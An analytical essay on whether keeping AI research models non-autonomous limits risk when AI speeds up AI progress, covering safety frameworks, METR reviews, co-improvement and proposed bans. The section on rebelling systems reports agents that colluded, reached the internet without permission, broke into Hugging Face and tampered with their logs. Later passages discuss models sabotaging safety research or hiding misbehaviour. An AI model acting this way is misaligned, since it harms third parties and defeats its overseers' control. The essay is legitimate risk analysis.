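Bengio and others who want to withhold autonomy worry mainly about what an AI system might do if it could act on its own. A critic can share that worry and still object that speed is dangerous too:

1. Non-autonomous reasoning models make AI progress faster.
2. Faster progress leaves companies less time to test models and build safeguards, and governments less time to respond.
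3. People can use what they learn along the way to build agents.
4. Withholding autonomy therefore doesn't remove the danger.

The evidence supports the claim that such models speed up progress, but not any particular estimate of how much. Under the growth formulas, if people still did a tenth of the work, overall progress would be up to about twice as fast as before, or nearly five times as fast if everyone also followed advice as good as the best researchers' judgement.

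The claim about lost time follows almost by arithmetic, but lost time matters more for some threats than for others. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out that AI can speed up some threats more than the defences against them. AI might help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to one person at a time. In cybersecurity, where attack and defence are both mostly digital, defenders have a better chance of keeping up.

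The claim about building agents is hard to dispute, because a faster kernel or a better training method works just as well for a model that will act as for one that will only answer questions. Other developers may find or copy these methods, and Chan, Winter and colleagues cite an estimate that openly available models are about four months behind the best closed ones.

A faster pace does not by itself defeat the case for withholding autonomy. A critic would have to show that the world is no safer with the policy than without it. The same model with autonomy would usually speed up research at least as much, and it could also act against the people in charge of it. The objection therefore supports limiting the pace as well, more than it supports letting models act. It counts against the policy itself only if withholding autonomy slows safety research much more than other research, or makes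 careful companies fall behind careless ones.

### A system that rebels and progress that is too fast

The objection is persuasive partly because people use "losing control of AI" to mean either that an AI system acts against its overseers or that progress is too fast for overseers to keep up, even if the systems are obedient.

An incident at OpenAI in 2026 shows the danger from systems that act. According to Chan, Winter and colleagues, the company gave roughly 1,200 agents separate cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to obtain private information. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions. A model that executes nothing itself could not have done any of this. It could still give dishonest advice or write harmful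 code that somebody runs without reading, so withholding autonomy greatly reduces the danger but doesn't eliminate it.

Withholding autonomy helps prevent progress that is too fast mainly by slowing the self-improvement loop, but it may also help people understand what they are overseeing. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets, and warns that researchers who stop doing hands-on work could lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors. People who carry out each step themselves should keep more of that knowledge. But a good AI adviser can produce more ideas and code than they have time to study, which widens the gap.

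Withholding autonomy does even less to prevent misuse. A government or criminal group with an excellent adviser still gains an advantage over those without one. Bengio, the best-known advocate of non-agentic AI, co-wrote the article by Chan, Winter and colleagues with senior figures from OpenAI and Anthropic. The article treats the speed of progress, the loss of human oversight and the concentration of power as separate risks. It also warns that an intelligence explosion could lead to biological and cyber attacks sooner. Bengio has therefore publicly accepted much of the objection, and his own organisation's safety case for its predictor excludes deliberate misuse.

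The two dangers also affect each other. METR examined Anthropic's August 2026 risk report twice. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the danger that the company's models might work against it. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July, mainly because the models weren't capable enough rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly light and based only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication but requested no redactions.

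If today's agents are safe mainly because their abilities are limited, faster progress will end that protection sooner. A rule against letting models act on their own doesn't weaken in the same way, although more capable models may be better at misleading the people who follow their advice.

### How much faster is too fast

Defenders of non-autonomous models can reply that a limited speed-up is very different from an intelligence explosion. An invented example shows how much this matters. A company produces a new generation of models every 12 months, and the safeguards for each one take nine months. Six of those months are research, which AI can speed up. The other three are for things that nobody can hurry, such as public consultation on a new rule. If capabilities advance *g* times as fast as before and safety research goes *s* times as fast, the safeguards are ready in time when:

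3 + 6/s ≤ 12/g

| Pace of capabilities | Months until the next generation | Speed-up that safety research needs |
|---|---|---|
| Old pace | 12 | None |
| 1.5 times | 8 | 1.2 times |
| 2 times | 6 | 2 times |
| 3 times | 4 | 6 times |
| 4 times | 3 | No speed-up is enough |

At 1.5 times the old pace, the company needs only a little help from AI to finish its safeguards in time. At four times the old pace, it can't finish in time no matter how good its safety researchers are, because the three fixed months use up all the time available.

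An accelerating pace would pass every line in this table. Chan, Winter and colleagues calculate that if AI did all AI research, and recent estimates of the returns to research effort still held, the pace could rise tenfold within about a year and a half. A year's worth of today's progress would then take about five weeks. If people keep a fixed share of the work, the extra research labour stops growing, so the pace can't accelerate this way.

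This reply is strong, but it depends on how high the limit is. Very good advice could raise the pace to nearly five times the old one, by the upper figure, and that would be too fast in this example. If a model's research taste kept improving with each generation, progress could in principle keep accelerating even with people doing their usual share.

### People who could stop

A loop that needs a person at every step has an important advantage over agents because it stops if people do nothing. To stop a large group of agents, somebody has to notice the problem, find every copy and shut it down. Chan, Winter and colleagues worry that future agents could spread beyond their developers' computers.

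Companies do sometimes pause development. Turing Post, a technology newsletter, reports that after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on models it intended to deploy while it made its training environments more secure. But this came after OpenAI's agents had done something alarming. A company that used good advice from an AI to move twice as fast might never have such an incident, so it would have no obvious moment to stop.

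People may also want to stop but feel unable to. In September, according to Brinsa, Anthropic's chief executive called on the industry to slow down, but in October METR still put the company's progress at about twice its old pace. Anthropic explains part of the difficulty in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Earlier versions committed the company to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. It has dropped that approach because, if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

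So requiring human approval makes it possible to stop, but gives no single company much reason to do so. It would be most valuable as part of an agreement between companies or governments. Companies in such an agreement could slow down just by approving fewer steps, although outsiders would still need a way to check that they had slowed down.

### Safety research and the agents that do it

Another reply is that the same models can speed up safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, an August 2026 study at Anthropic, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents work as alignment researchers. The agents reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and flattery. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

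This is good evidence that AI can help with safety, but it also counts against withholding autonomy, because agents did the work. A company without agents might have to give up much of the gain. We don't know how much, because nobody gave a comparable group of researchers the same model purely as an adviser. Because the failures were measurable, a fixed search loop could have scored proposals automatically and might have achieved part of the result.

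Losing some of the gain could still be worthwhile. Suppose, in the example above, that agents would triple the pace of capabilities progress, while advice alone would raise it by 50%. To be ready in time, safety research would have to go six times as fast with agents, but only 1.2 times as fast with advice alone. The company could then lose most of the help that agents give its safety researchers and still be better prepared for its next model. It would be worse prepared if withholding autonomy barely slowed capabilities but took away most of the help with safety.

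Safety research may also be harder to speed up than other research. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest this could happen because safety is harder to measure. A company can easily tell whether a model solves more mathematics problems, but a model that has learned to hide its misbehaviour may look as if it has improved. The Anthropic study covered failures that researchers already knew how to measure, so it provides little evidence about these harder cases. The TASTE results showed that models are also unreliable at choosing safety projects. Turing Post reports that OpenAI says it cannot assume safety work will keep up.

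Agents that do safety research are also in an unusually good position to cause harm. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August report, lists the eight routes to catastrophe that Anthropic considered. The first two are models deliberately doing poor safety research in general, and models undermining particular safety projects. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that AI systems might eventually produce much of the research behind its risk assessments, and that readers should then consider whether the systems have manipulated it. A non-autonomous adviser could also give bad safety advice, but people would run the experiments and see the results for themselves.

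As a compromise, a company could let agents work only on narrow safety problems with reliable tests, and have models give only advice on everything else. That would keep some of the gains reported in the August study. The company would have to enforce that limit, though, because a method that makes models follow instructions better also makes them more useful for building new models.

### Co-improvement

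Weston and Foerster want people and AI to do AI research together. They expect this "co-improvement" to reach superintelligence sooner and more safely than AI working alone would, and they don't see the faster pace as a drawback.

Weston and Foerster expect research collaboration between people and AI to be faster for two reasons. People and AI are currently good at different things, so a team of both should do better research than either alone. And AI companies have made models much better at coding by training them for it, so they could probably do the same for research collaboration. Weston and Foerster want new benchmarks and training data for each part of the work, from choosing problems to analysing errors. They point out that researchers took many wrong turns before finding past breakthroughs, such as the combination of the ImageNet picture collection and the AlexNet network. A good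 AI collaborator might shorten that search.

The safety argument is that people who take part in every step have more chances to steer. For example, they can notice that a goal leaves out something people need before a system has spent months pursuing it. Weston and Foerster also expect collaboration to help fix AI's flaws, and suggest that a system with superhuman skill at machine-learning theory could help make AI provably safe.

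But co-improvement does not mean withholding autonomy. Weston and Foerster want to build "collaborative AI agents", and their plan includes people and AI jointly running multi-step experiments. It keeps people involved in the research without requiring them to approve each step. The claim that co-improvement would be faster is also an untested prediction, and it is most plausible while AI still has important weaknesses. Weston and Foerster expect AI to outpace people in more and more areas. When it does, keeping people involved will slow the research, and each human step a company removes will speed it up more than the one before. A company that adopted co-improvement because it was faster would then have a reason to abandon it.

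### Whether a strong reasoner can stay passive

Some critics doubt that companies can get excellent reasoning from AI without giving it agency. The writer Gwern Branwen made the classic version of this argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). He argued that agents will beat passive tools economically because they don't have to wait for people, and that they will reason better because good thinking itself involves choosing actions. A system that can decide which data to study, how long to think about a problem and when to use a calculator or a database should learn more than one that can't.

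The history of language models since then partly supports this argument, because companies now train their best reasoning models by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for reaching correct answers. But training a model as an agent is different from letting it act as one. The TasteVal results suggest that a strong model makes research decisions almost as well when it can't write and run code, at least on short tasks.

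This leaves a developer with two ways to withhold autonomy. It could train a model as an agent and then only let it answer questions. Almost all the evidence of fast research comes from models trained this way, but they may have learned goals of their own, which could influence their advice. Or the developer could train a predictor that never learns to pursue goals, as Bengio proposes with Scientist AI. That addresses the danger of hidden goals more directly, but nobody has shown that such a predictor can match the best current models at research. The objection about pace therefore applies fully to Scientist AI only if Bengio's approach works about as well as he hopes.

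### What companies count as a warning sign

If a fast loop with people in it is dangerous, companies' safety frameworks should be able to detect one. Anthropic sets a threshold for AI that automates research in important fields, though for now it applies the threshold only to AI research. A model reaches it if the model could fully replace the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the company sees "dramatic acceleration". That term means AI progress has doubled in pace and the automation of research or engineering plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase.

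Doubling the pace of progress means making two years' worth of progress in one. Suppose a company normally triples its training compute each year and also makes its algorithms three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 9 times. At twice the pace, the gain in one year would be 81 times (9 × 9). If compute still only tripled, the algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient, a software gain that normally takes three years (3 × 3 × 3).

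| Framework | Ability to replace researchers | Pace |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Replaces all research staff at up to five times the cost | Progress doubles, plausibly because of automation |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A superhuman research-scientist agent | A generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Automates any of Google's AI research teams at similar cost | AI has made progress substantially faster than in the past |

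The OpenAI row describes the higher of two levels in the company's Preparedness Framework. A model reaches the lower level if it helps researchers as much as giving each of them a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant would. A model that only advised could in principle meet that standard, because it concerns how much help people get. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework treats acceleration and automation as separate levels. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, reports that the model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists neither level as reached.

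All three frameworks therefore have a pace-based test that doesn't require autonomy. Anthropic also had one before its current policy. In March 2025, it split its AI research threshold into two, one for automating entry-level research and one for causing dramatic acceleration.

Two details of Anthropic's test could still exclude a fast loop with people in it. The company doesn't count progress that comes from more staff, more computing power or "general productivity". It is unclear whether doubling researchers' productivity through good advice would count as automation. The test also requires that the trend seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. An adviser that doubled the pace once but didn't increase it further would fail that condition, although it would halve the time available for safeguards.

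Autonomy is one criterion in a separate Anthropic threshold, which covers misaligned AI in high-stakes settings. The threshold applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have access to sensitive assets, and that have at least a moderate capacity to act autonomously and deceive people. A company that withheld autonomy could reasonably argue that its models stayed below this threshold no matter how fast its research went. Anthropic's policy therefore separates the danger of misaligned AI from the danger of rapid AI research fairly well.

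### Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold

In its August risk report, Anthropic said that its models did not meet the threshold for automated research and that the risk was low, but it was less confident than before. According to a news story on Webull, the company said its most concrete tests were "saturating", meaning better models no longer score noticeably higher.

In its November review of this part of the report, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, even though it thought they might already have crossed the early warning threshold. It had been more critical of the company's February report, saying it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low based on that report's evidence alone.

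Around the same time, Anthropic told investors in a filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the standard for dramatic acceleration. Cotra thinks METR's findings show that it already has.

Crossing the threshold would not require Anthropic to slow down by any particular amount. In the summary of its plans for this threshold, Anthropic lists ambitious security projects, complete records of its AI development, regular alignment tests, better attempts to break its own safeguards, and published risk reports with outside review. These measures would help people understand a fast loop, but none of them limits its pace. Mowshowitz expects that if a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, the company will change the threshold or find another way to ignore it.

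### Definitions that leave people out

The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published on 30 November 2026, defines recursive self-improvement as the full automation of AI research, with no need for human intervention. A loop in which people approve every step would not qualify, however fast it was. But the institute also uses a broader term, AI R&D automation, for the growing delegation of research work to AI. It warns that the resulting speed-up could outpace people's ability to measure what models can do, assess the risks and test safeguards. The institute therefore recognises that progress can become too fast while people are still involved.

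Other researchers define automation even more broadly. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, which reports on a July 2025 workshop at a Georgetown University research centre, counts any use of AI that speeds up AI research as automation. Chan, Padarath and colleagues explicitly include using AI only to suggest hypotheses. Under these definitions, a non-autonomous adviser automates research.

The choice of definition could soon have legal consequences in the United States. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. In November, Reason magazine reported that Casar wanted the next Congress to prioritize a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI.

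The narrower ban could cover very different things depending on how Congress wrote it. If it used the British institute's definition, a company could comply by having an employee approve each step. Employees would then have a chance to object, but at a company in a hurry they might approve almost everything. If the ban covered any AI that helps build better AI, it could apply to the code-completion tools that programmers have used for years. The broader bill might more easily cover a self-improvement loop that includes people, since its pause on advanced AI development would apply whether people or agents did the research.

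Lawmakers could avoid this problem by regulating the results of research instead of who does it. Chan, Winter and colleagues want policymakers to consider several options, including a limit on how much capabilities can increase in a given period. Such a limit would apply equally to agents, advisers and people working alone. The researchers warn that it could delay AI's benefits, and that a government might abuse it to hold back every company except a favourite.

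A limit on pace would also be hard to enforce. METR's estimates of Anthropic's pace varied greatly with the assumptions used. If the law had capped progress at twice the old pace, regulators could not have said with confidence whether the company had broken it. Tadepalli would rather cap experiment compute, which should be easier to measure because regulators can count chips. That cap would also slow a loop that relied on advice, since people would still need chips to test the ideas.
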